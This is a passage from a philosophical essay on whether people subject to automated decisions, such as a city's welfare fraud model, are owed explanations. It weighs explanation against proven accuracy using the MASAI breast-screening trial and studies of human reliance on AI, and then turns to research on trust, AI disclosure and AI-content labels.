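Once public campaigns had made the method known, recipients could compare the averages with their own records and correct the mistakes. They did not need a detailed account of how the system had produced their particular notice. This is an easy case for Vredenburgh's view, however, because the faulty rule can be stated in one sentence. If a model combines hundreds of facts in ways nobody chose, a general description may not show a claimant where it went wrong in her case.

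### What explanations cost

Vredenburgh sets out a dilemma for the fifth premise. Simple explanations are easy to provide but may be too crude to use, while detailed ones may be accurate but intelligible only to experts. Tailoring each explanation to the person receiving it could solve this, but decision-makers would have to collect a lot of data about people and document every step of every decision.

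Vredenburgh proposes explaining only the general rules and leaving the rest to advisers. An institution could keep using a complicated model and describe it with simpler rules that are approximately true. To show why advisers are needed, she cites a pilot project in Indiana that automated decisions about welfare eligibility. Some applicants received notices saying only that they had failed to cooperate. State senator Vi Simpson recalled that people used to be able to phone a caseworker, who would tell them which document or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. An adviser who sees many cases can also spot patterns that no single claimant would, so the effort of finding them is spread across those cases.

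Vredenburgh argues that the burden is tolerable because the law already requires explanations in several fields. British guidance tells employers to have clear disciplinary rules and to record their reasons for acting on them. The United States has no general right to explanation, but lenders there must give specific reasons for refusing credit, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. These duties show that institutions can manage to give reasons of some kind, but not that the reasons are good enough for self-advocacy, which the premise requires.

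Vredenburgh also thinks that explaining an algorithm's decisions takes less effort than explaining a person's, since software can generate the explanations. This is probably the weakest part of the case because, as Rudin points out, a simplified model used to explain an algorithm must be wrong somewhere. Vredenburgh acknowledges that such models can give an illusion of understanding, and offers a fallback for systems that are hard to explain.

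The fallback depends on what the institution is deciding. If it imposes serious harms or withholds something people are entitled to, it may not use an opaque procedure that prevents them from learning how to follow the rules. If it distributes benefits that people compete for, it may give more abstract explanations, as long as everyone is equally well placed to use them. A single employer's decision about a job application therefore requires less explanation than a decision to stop a welfare benefit. On this view, the city would sometimes have to give up a model that it could not explain.

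### Planning without knowing the rules

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) separately supports the claim about agency by imagining that everyone who wants a government job must fill in a questionnaire for an algorithm called GOV-1. GOV-1 is fair and chooses better candidates than any human panel or rival program. The government answers for GOV-1's mistakes, and rejected applicants can ask another system to reconsider their applications. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who hopes for such a job therefore cannot tell whether to work for higher grades, join an exchange programme or keep her role in the student union. She also cannot judge how much of the rest of her life is worth giving up for the job.

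The example removes the usual grounds for complaint about opaque systems, yet something still seems wrong. Vaassen argues that people subject to an opaque system lack causal explanations, which would tell them which changes in the input would change the result. Without these explanations, they do not know how to influence the result. When the system's decisions are important enough, they therefore lose some of their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals, which is what Vaassen means by autonomy. A review of more than 100 texts on explainable AI had listed 28 things people want from it, but Vaassen found no mention of this loss to the people affected.

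For the sake of autonomy, people need to know the patterns that hold in most cases. They need to know that hardly anyone gets the job without a degree, but not that a Twitter name without numerals raises the chances of one small group of applicants by 0.02%. Researchers can look for such patterns with post hoc methods. Applicants should also learn of several ways to change the result, because their circumstances differ. One person may find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode, while someone else may find it easier to move.

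Vaassen would tell borrowers what makes the algorithm approve a loan, while Vredenburgh would tell them the rules and what makes people repay. The difference matters when an algorithm relies on a proxy. If GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs and students learn this, they may join just to improve their chances, and membership will become a worse sign of skill in argument. Vredenburgh's explanation encourages people to develop the skill itself, but it is less useful to a good debater whom GOV-1 rejects because they never joined a club.

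Vaassen accepts that transparency has other drawbacks. Applicants from richer families may more easily acquire whatever the algorithm rewards, such as a degree from an expensive private university. Decision-makers may also stop relying on good reasons that only experts can appreciate, a danger Vaassen takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. The argument is therefore a reason for disclosure that other considerations can outweigh.

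The case for advance knowledge is less clear in fraud detection than in hiring. An honest claimant should not have to avoid moving house to escape suspicion. But if she knows that people who move and change jobs in the same year are often flagged, she can keep her tenancy agreement and payslips in case a caseworker asks for them. Someone hiding an income could prepare too, so the city has to weigh the honest claimant's interest in knowing against the risk of helping fraudsters.

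### Decisions by people and by machines

Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen argued in 2022 that the right to explanation applies to decisions by humans as well as machines. They imagine an overworked doctor who phones a patient, tells her that she has heart problems and needs surgery, and explains nothing. She has as much reason to complain as if a computer had made the diagnosis. People happily let software choose their music or their route home, so machine decision-making cannot be wrong in itself. There are also always people who chose to use the machine and can answer for that choice.

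Jongepier and Keymolen base the right on deliberative agency, the ability to make judgements and plans for one's own reasons. People need knowledge to do this, but nobody has a right to all the knowledge that would help. On their account, a person has a right to knowledge only if some person or institution is responsible for her lacking it and the knowledge matters to her central goals or way of life. A driver who arrives late because nobody told him about a blocked roundabout had no right to that information.

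Withholding an explanation has been compared with lying. In an example from Kant, a borrower falsely promises to repay a loan, so the lender gives money away without having chosen to. A patient who must decide about surgery without understanding why a doctor recommends it also lacks real control over the choice. The comparison has limits, since a liar tries to create a false belief and someone who withholds an explanation may not. Still, it shows why a technical answer the patient cannot understand does not count as an explanation.

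Vredenburgh agrees that the right covers human decisions, as her use of *The Trial* suggests. Amsterdam therefore still had a moral duty to explain its choice of whom to investigate after it dropped Smart Check and went back to relying on caseworkers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes special rights in European data protection law concerning decisions based solely on automated processing, but the moral argument gives no reason to limit the duty to explain to those decisions. If the duty were limited in that way, the city could escape it by paying someone to confirm every flag.

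### Whether an automated system has reasons

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) adopts Vredenburgh's view of what it takes to establish a right, but doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want. If the systems cannot, the fourth premise fails, because an explanation that is impossible to give cannot be a necessary protection.

Suppose a bank's system refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. Knowing the reason may tell her what to change, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know why loan history counts. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might simply correlate with wealth. According to Taylor, she is asking for the motives and justification behind the decision, and an automated system has none. The system may have reasons "by proxy", meaning those of the company that uses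 it, but companies often keep their reasons secret.

Taylor adds that, with very complex models, it may not be possible to find out which facts made a difference. Taylor also argues that if people had a right to all the information that would satisfy their reasons for wanting explanations, banks, hospitals and governments would face far more scrutiny than human bank managers ever did. Taylor doesn't regard this extra scrutiny as an objection by itself, but thinks it raises the standard that the case for a right must meet.

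Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without finding out why. Taylor compares this with Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on whether particular men hate them.

The objection about reasons has less force against Vredenburgh than against someone who wants the model's own reasons. Vredenburgh distinguishes the reasons that motivated a decision-maker from the reasons that count in favour of a rule, and asks mainly for the latter. The city can defend its use of the fraud score even though the model has no motives. Jongepier and Keymolen likewise want explanations from the people responsible for the system. A company's refusal to give its reasons is no argument against a right to them, since the right is supposed to prevent such refusals.

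The objection is still partly right. The fraud model may have learned that moving house is correlated with fraud, while nobody at the company or the city knows why. The city's only honest reason for counting a move would then be that the pattern appeared in past cases. A claimant could dispute that reason, for example by pointing out that investigators had checked some districts more than others. But she would not learn what moving house has to do with fraud, because there may be no explanation to give her.

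Information about outcomes does not fill this gap. The city's error rates can show that it treats one group worse than another, but a claimant cannot learn from them which fact in her file is wrong, nor can the student in Vaassen's example learn what to study. Taylor does not show how information about outcomes would protect individual autonomy, leaving that to a more developed proposal.

### Whether other protections would work better

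In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject a right to explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to have specific bureaucratic decisions explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision-making system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people need. They also think defenders of the right have no good grounds for demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and scientific policy.

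That last complaint does not apply to Vredenburgh, or to Jongepier and Keymolen, because they hold human decisions to the same standard. The claim that other protections work better is more serious because it contradicts the fourth premise. The city could, for instance, have a second caseworker re-examine every file before stopping a benefit. This might correct more mistakes than a letter of explanation, because it would also protect people who are too frightened to object. Only a quarter of those the city wrongly accuses raise an objection, and better letters might not increase that share much.

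But a second review would protect only one of the three abilities. It would not help claimants comment on the rules before the council adopts them or plan around them afterwards. A critic would have to find a substitute for explanation for the other two abilities as well, or argue that they matter less than Vredenburgh thinks. Vredenburgh does recognise that institutions can sometimes do better by making self-advocacy less important. If a society offers very few routes to a good position, creating more may be fairer than advising everyone on how to compete.

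Karlan and Kugelberg concede that in some cases only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Rarity alone seems a poor reason to deny one. A defendant's right to a lawyer matters most to the minority who would otherwise get the wrong verdict, and everyone has it because nobody can identify that minority in advance. But if explanations were expensive and hardly ever caught a mistake that other checks had missed, the case for a right to them would fail because of the cost. Research is needed to find out how often they catch such mistakes, and the answer may differ between a welfare office and a bank.

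### When nobody can state the criteria in advance

The most direct challenge to the fifth premise comes from Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026). They argue that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone independent can check it. These two requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover their criteria instead of applying ones set beforehand.

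An official who checks whether someone's income is below a legal limit can easily show the calculation. But a panel choosing the head of a research institute may recognise the best candidate from many small signs that its members could not fully list. If they must give reasons that an outsider can check, they may start to rely on years of experience and numbers of publications, and choose a worse candidate. Cordasco and Véliz find the same kind of conflict between explaining decisions and making good ones in AI systems. A general duty to give detailed explanations would therefore systematically make decisions worse, and they conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself justify such a duty. They accept that institutions sometimes owe detailed explanations on grounds of legality, fairness or trust. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making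 Should Exist*, had already defended a right to explanation based on trust.

Vredenburgh could reply that she asks only for general rules, which leave an institution free to use a more accurate model. But this does not entirely resolve the conflict, because if the rules are only approximately true of the model, the city keeps its accuracy by giving claimants a less reliable explanation. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a promotion or a research post, but it is harder to justify when the city is taking away someone's income.

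Decisions of that kind often have established criteria, which helps Vredenburgh's case. The law sets out who is entitled to a benefit, but the city still has to find out which files are worth investigating. It could therefore separate the decision to investigate from the decision to stop a benefit. It might choose files with a model that it can describe only in general terms, but stop a benefit only on the basis of a legal rule and evidence about the claimant, and explain both to her. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) supports a similar division. It argues that people can explain even high-risk decisions that an opaque system has supported, but warns against uses of AI that reduce people to checking its outputs.

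Lara Sánchez (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, also accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle, but holds that a lack of explanation may sometimes be justified. One plausible case is not explaining why a file was chosen for review, since an honest claimant may lose only some time.

The division works only if caseworkers investigate. If they stop a benefit because the score was high, the model has in effect made the decision, and the city has no other reason to give. Since caseworkers clear only one in six of the honest people flagged in group B, the city would have to show what evidence the caseworkers had against the rest.

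## Whether proven accuracy can replace explanation

If the city cannot explain why its model flagged a claimant, it might instead offer evidence that the model is usually right. Some philosophers think such evidence is enough, at least for certain decisions. They would judge a model the way doctors judge a medicine, by testing whether it works.

### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that where causal knowledge is poor, putting explainability before accuracy can leave patients undiagnosed. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they understand the forces acting on it, but doctors often know much less about causes. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Explanations have also misled them. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer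 from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls London's reasoning an argument from consistency, because it holds models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

A well-known case tests the argument. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of dying, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care and so fewer of them died. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could see and correct. London replies that the network was right about who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. That is true, but testing the network on the hospitals' records would not have exposed the mistake, because the asthma patients had survived more often. Finding it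 required knowing how the hospitals had treated them.

London would therefore allow a model only for tasks it has been tested on. Developers would try it on varied data, compare it with usual care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards. London rejects a general demand for explainability, but this approach still requires a lot of transparency. A hospital cannot limit a model to the task it was tested on without knowing what that task was, where the data came from and how the tests turned out.

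### Believing a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base a similar position on a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. For example, under this theory, doctors are justified in believing the results of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses if the program is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, checking that they do not depend on quirks of the model, looking at how similar systems have performed, and asking experts.

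Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation software can do this job. A doctor who uses a second program to make sense of the first needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a model that people can follow directly, such as the two-fact fraud formula, because nobody needs a second program to read it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a program's reliability justifies believing its result but doesn't settle how to act on it. For example, a reliable program might detect a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the program and put safety first. Doctors still have to weigh the risks and, with adult patients, discuss what the patient wants. Durán and Jongsma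 think a doctor can do this by explaining the treatments, without explaining the algorithm.

### Which decisions need reasons

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that people demand explanations of the wrong thing, because whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the harm it can do, regardless of who or what makes it. For example, a father expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but he doesn't mind if she can't say why she started dancing.

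When software labels a mole malignant, the only consequence is a biopsy, and dermatologists also find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like, so Robbins would judge the software by its results. He takes the same view of a program that recognised cardiac arrests in emergency calls with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and did so about 30 seconds sooner. He thinks the program cannot cause harm, since an operator working alone would have missed the cases it misses. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to rely on it and miss cases they would otherwise have caught.

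For serious decisions, Robbins is stricter than most defenders of explainability. He argues that a lender must explain why it refused a loan, so it should not use machine learning to make that decision at all. He adds that people can check an explainable model's reasons only if they already know which reasons are acceptable, and in that case a programmer could write them down as rules. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) reply in *Justifiability and AI* that people may know which factors should count without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might decide to consider only college grades and test scores, and still need a model to find the combination that identifies the most talented applicants. The reply is convincing, though a school with two inputs could use a model simple enough for anyone to read.

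Robbins also separates explanation from transparency. The mole software performed worse on dark skin, so patients and doctors need to know how well it works for different groups, even if nobody has to explain individual classifications.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Anyone who thinks medical AI must be explainable has to account for the results of MASAI, a large Swedish trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main findings. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

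The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. The percentages are from epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

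| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The sensitivity figure combines the first two rows:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\%$$

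Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%. But screening can find cancers that would never have harmed anyone, which raises sensitivity without helping the women. The fall in interval cancers would be better evidence of a benefit, but it was not statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, is nevertheless optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

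### What a screened woman is still owed

It would be hard to defend withholding this software from women until somebody can explain its scores. A woman at a screening clinic is also in a different position from a welfare claimant. She and the clinic want the same thing, and if the clinic calls her back, further tests will show whether she has cancer. Her doctor can then use those tests to explain the diagnosis.

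She does need to know the limits of the screening. By the figures above, about 15 in every 1,000 women get a false alarm and 6.4 have a cancer detected, so roughly seven in ten of those called back do not have cancer. Screening with AI still misses about a fifth of cancers, so a clear result is no reason to ignore a lump. She might also ask whether the results hold for women like her. According to epocrates, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density.

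A woman who develops cancer after a clear result can also reasonably ask how many people looked at her scan, since the software's score may have meant that only one radiologist read it. She can ask, too, whether the software marked something that a radiologist dismissed. She could learn both from good records, but would probably learn little from a technical account of the score.

The clinic also has to show that the evidence applies to the software it now uses, because proof of a model's accuracy, unlike proof that aspirin works, can go out of date. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of a commercial program and sent only the scans with the highest score to two radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that this version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while version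 2.1 did so for 93.5%. An update could therefore change which women get a second reader. A clinic's own data can also cause problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers installed a different program at 12 sites, they found that the data had shifted and had to reset the program's threshold.

### People between the model and the result

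Gommers and colleagues measured how well radiologists performed with the software, but developers often report only the accuracy of the software alone. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman draws on several experiments to argue that this figure is a poor guide to the final decisions, because people may ignore a good model or follow a bad one.

Max Schemmer and colleagues asked people in 2023 whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of software with 86% accuracy, and could then change their minds. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the software. Buijsman blames under-reliance, since participants kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements. That cannot be the whole explanation. Someone who starts at 55.5% and adopts the software's answer in a random 28% of disagreements should end up at about 64%:

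$$0.555 + 0.28 \times (0.86 - 0.555) \approx 0.64$$

So the participants may have switched in the wrong cases, or they may have seen reviews on which the software did worse than usual.

Telling people how accurate a model is may not help them much. In a 2019 study by Ming Yin and colleagues, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% when told it was 60% accurate. Knowing the fraud model's error rate might therefore do little to change how a caseworker treats its flags.

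Better software can make people careless. In 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters given 85% accurate software did worse than those given 75% accurate software, and spent less time on the task. In a 2023 study of 758 consultants, those using the language model GPT-4 did 40% better than a control group at developing product ideas, but 23% worse on a business problem for which the model lacked context. Those who also received brief training in using GPT-4 did even worse on that problem. Models have improved since then, so the 23% figure may be out of date, but people can still fail to notice when a task is beyond their tool.

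These studies give good reason to distrust a model's accuracy figure as a forecast of results, but less reason to expect explanations to help. Experiments with common explanation methods have mostly found little benefit. Buijsman thinks those methods fail because they do not give people real understanding, and he has some evidence that better explanations could. In a 2024 study by Nicolas Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. When the chatbot became less accurate, those who had received no explanations kept relying on it as before. In a few other studies, explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check reduced over-reliance.

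A defender of proven accuracy can accept all this and test people and software together, as the Swedish researchers did. Buijsman agrees that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, concern for outcomes gives no reason to replace it with a less accurate explainable one.

They still disagree more about what happens after a mistake. A claimant may accept every fact in her file and still think the city reasoned badly from them, and she can't learn what the reasoning was from error rates. Buijsman also accepts the procedural arguments, including Vredenburgh's about informed self-advocacy, which would hold even if explanations never changed a result.

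### Keeping the model away from the final decision

Buijsman would require an explanation of the decision and let the model remain opaque. This works only if the decision does not largely repeat the model's output. One sepsis program suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would help decide between them. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the program.

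Buijsman takes another example from John Zerilli and colleagues, who describe a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee examines the rest without help from the software, and can give the reasons for any refusal. He thinks the approved claims need no explanation. But if the software approves one group's claims more readily, members of another group will wait longer and face more scrutiny, even if the insurer pays them in the end. Nobody would notice this unless the insurer published approval rates and waiting times by group.

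The city could adapt this arrangement by mixing flagged files with randomly chosen ones and hiding the scores from caseworkers. Caseworkers would then have to find evidence of fraud in the file, because its selection for review would be weaker evidence. The random files would also help the city estimate how much fraud the model misses. However, some people whom the model did not flag would face a review.

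The MASAI trial fits this solution less well, because the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists judging the scans. Buijsman prefers the design of another Swedish trial, in which software and a radiologist read the scans independently. That trial found that one radiologist plus AI was no worse at detecting cancer than two radiologists. But the MASAI radiologists also did well, so his rule is better understood as a presumption that a good trial can overturn, at least where a further test follows.

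### Justifying a decision without explaining the model

Babic and colleagues think people subject to automated decisions need a justification more than an explanation. Like Vredenburgh, they distinguish the reasons that moved a decision-maker from the reasons that count in favour of a decision. An appeal judge, for example, usually considers whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not investigate hidden motives. Babic and colleagues believe a model that is reliable and justifiable deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

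In one example, a model ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the rest go to healthy Black patients in their twenties. Tom, who is 57th, asks why. The hospital has to defend the order itself, by considering how much each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and whether race has played any part. Explaining how each fact affected Tom's rank would not make the order acceptable. Transparency alone does not make a rule acceptable. If a rule lowered a patient's chances for driving a red sports car, everyone could understand it, and they would trust it less because they understood it.

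Babic and colleagues think people, not software, should write these justifications. They consider justifications most important for decisions that have severe effects or involve scarce resources, and unnecessary for each trade a financial algorithm makes. For cases in between, an organisation could provide them on request.

This usefully corrects the idea that a list of influential facts is a reason. But a decision can have a sound justification and still result from a bad process. Babic and colleagues concede that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Robbins imagines a model that correctly labels someone dangerous but does so because of his race, and thinks a judge should reject the label. To rule out a bad process, somebody has to find out what the model responds to. Tom, like the claimant whose file records a move she never made, also still needs to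 see his own data.

### Whether machines face a stricter standard

London, Durán and Jongsma, and Babic and colleagues point out that people are poor at explaining themselves. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues objected to holding AI to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers, arguing that human reasoning can't be effectively inspected either. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations justify a double standard.

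The answer may depend on what people are asking for. If Jongepier and Keymolen are right, someone who loses a benefit has the same claim to reasons whether a caseworker or a model made the decision. But it seems fair to test models more strictly than caseworkers. One faulty model can repeat the same mistake across all 20,000 files, while caseworkers' mistakes probably vary more. A model is also easier to test, because the city can run it again with one fact changed, which it cannot do with a caseworker who remembers the file.

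### Where accuracy can be proven

The argument from accuracy fits decisions whose results someone can check independently, such as screening for cancer or sorting emergency calls, especially if a wrong output leads only to another test. It also fits cases where even experts work by recognition and could not state their criteria. The argument for explanation fits decisions that take away something a person is entitled to, that depend on disputed standards, or that the person could correct by supplying a missing fact. Decisions to refuse a loan or stop a benefit therefore call for explanation even when the model is accurate.

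Choosing which claimants to investigate lies between the two. It resembles screening because a review follows, but the review is a much weaker check than a biopsy. A pathologist can find out whether a tumour is malignant without knowing what the software said. In the fraud case, the city's own investigators produced the labels used to train the model, and the caseworkers whose reviews seem to confirm its flags know that the model raised them. The city cannot offer proven accuracy in place of reasons until it has independent investigators re-examine a random sample of files.

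## Trust, and the duty to say that AI is involved

Claimants might still distrust the city's fraud model even if independent investigators re-examined a random sample of files and found the model accurate. Officials often hope that openness will earn people's trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill disputes two assumptions behind this hope: that people trust a system more when they know more about it, and that the city should want more trust.

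### Trust in the right places

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness depends on how a person or institution behaves. Bernie Madoff's clients trusted him for almost two decades while he took billions of dollars from them. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they thought it riskier than measles made the opposite mistake. O'Neill uses both examples in the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* and concludes that people should aim to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy.

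*Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) adds that judging trustworthiness means judging honesty, competence and reliability. In the welfare office's case, people would need to know whether its letters are true, whether its caseworkers can tell fraud from a muddled file, and whether the office will still be honest and competent next year. A survey asking claimants if they trust the office would not show any of this.

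Publishing information may not help people judge what to trust. O'Neill argues that people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source, ask questions and run some checks, but that much published material reaches readers who lack the time or knowledge to assess it. Publication also does little to prevent deception, which she regards as the main threat to trust. It can even make people less honest, because those who expect their writing to become public may "massage the truth", as when employers write bland references. C. Thi Nguyen takes up this point in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022). If the city published its caseworkers' notes, they might stop recording their doubts about a flag, and an auditor would lose the most useful part of the file.

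O'Neill also observes that reported trust fell in the same decades that demands for accountability grew. This is weak evidence against transparency, partly because, as she notes, people who tell pollsters they distrust the police still call them when they need help. Experiments test the link between transparency and trust more directly.

### What students made of a grading algorithm

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) ran an experiment with 103 students in an online course who graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient and inaccurate graders. One group saw only their final grade. A second group also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw the explanation together with the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

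Students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Because the students had also graded themselves, he could tell who had expected a higher grade.

| What students saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
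|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Transparency had no overall effect on trust. But among students who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than those who were satisfied. The explanation removed this difference, which returned when students also saw the original grades. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result, and concludes that designers should provide neither too little information nor too much.

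The groups were small, and each figure in the table is based on about 17 people on average. The experiment also doesn't show that the explanation made students' trust more justified. Students read that the algorithm corrected for bias, and they might have been just as reassured if that had been false. They could have checked the adjustment only against the original grades, and students who saw those grades lost the reassurance. A city that wanted only to raise trust would therefore have reason to send claimants a reassuring paragraph and leave out the data.

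Later research has not found a simple relationship between transparency and trust. *Algorithmic Transparency and User Perceptions* (2018) tested a program that guessed people's emotions from their writing. Transparency limited the damage to users' opinion of the program when its guess violated their expectations, but it could make the program seem less accurate to users whose expectations it had met. *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, an experiment with a dating site, describes the evidence on transparency and trust as inconsistent.

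### The cost of admitting to using AI

Kizilcec's students learned how an algorithm worked, whereas Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) exam
ines what happens when people disclose only that they have used AI. In each of their 13 experiments, people placed less trust in someone who disclosed it than in someone who didn't.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes research with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

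Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosing AI use lowers trust because it reduces legitimacy, the sense that someone is acting properly for the setting. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and reading a notice that dismissed a colleague. One group saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second. People who knew about ChatGPT found his way of working less typical, which made him seem less committed to his job and less authentic.

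People expect a manager to write a dismissal personally, so it may be a severe test. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) compared six kinds of writing in a study of 261 readers and found the clearest losses in emotional and interpersonal writing. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty both for messages written with AI assistance and for those written entirely by AI.

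These experiments measure how much people trust someone, but not whether that trust is justified. The people who saw a loading symbol had no particular reason to think that software had written the notice. If software had written it, their higher trust would have rested partly on a mistake, and the lower trust would have been better informed. But the lower trust could also reflect prejudice, since the notice was worded the same.

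### Labels on articles and images

Legislators hope that labels on AI-generated content will make people harder to mislead. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a label on a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. About half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the article.

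The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy, but did not change their support for the policy or their general concern about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short introduction to generative AI. The survey took place in mid-2024, when many people in Britain had heard little about the technology, so a label might have less effect now.

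Some studies find no effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policies. Of the people who saw an authorship label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the messages changed people's minds, how accurate people thought they were, or whether people intended to share them. A label can therefore inform readers of a message's origin without making the message less persuasive.

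Labels on images may have more serious side effects. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labelling the AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims they accompanied, as intended. But it also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and more hesitant about true claims with AI-generated images. People seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true, although it indicated only that the image was AI-generated.

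Research on fact-checking had already found a similar problem, the implied truth effect. When some posts carry a warning, people find the posts without one more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. It also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who attributed identical human-written Airbnb profiles either to people or to AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. The effect of labelling one item therefore depends on what people believe about the others.

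### A separate duty to tell people

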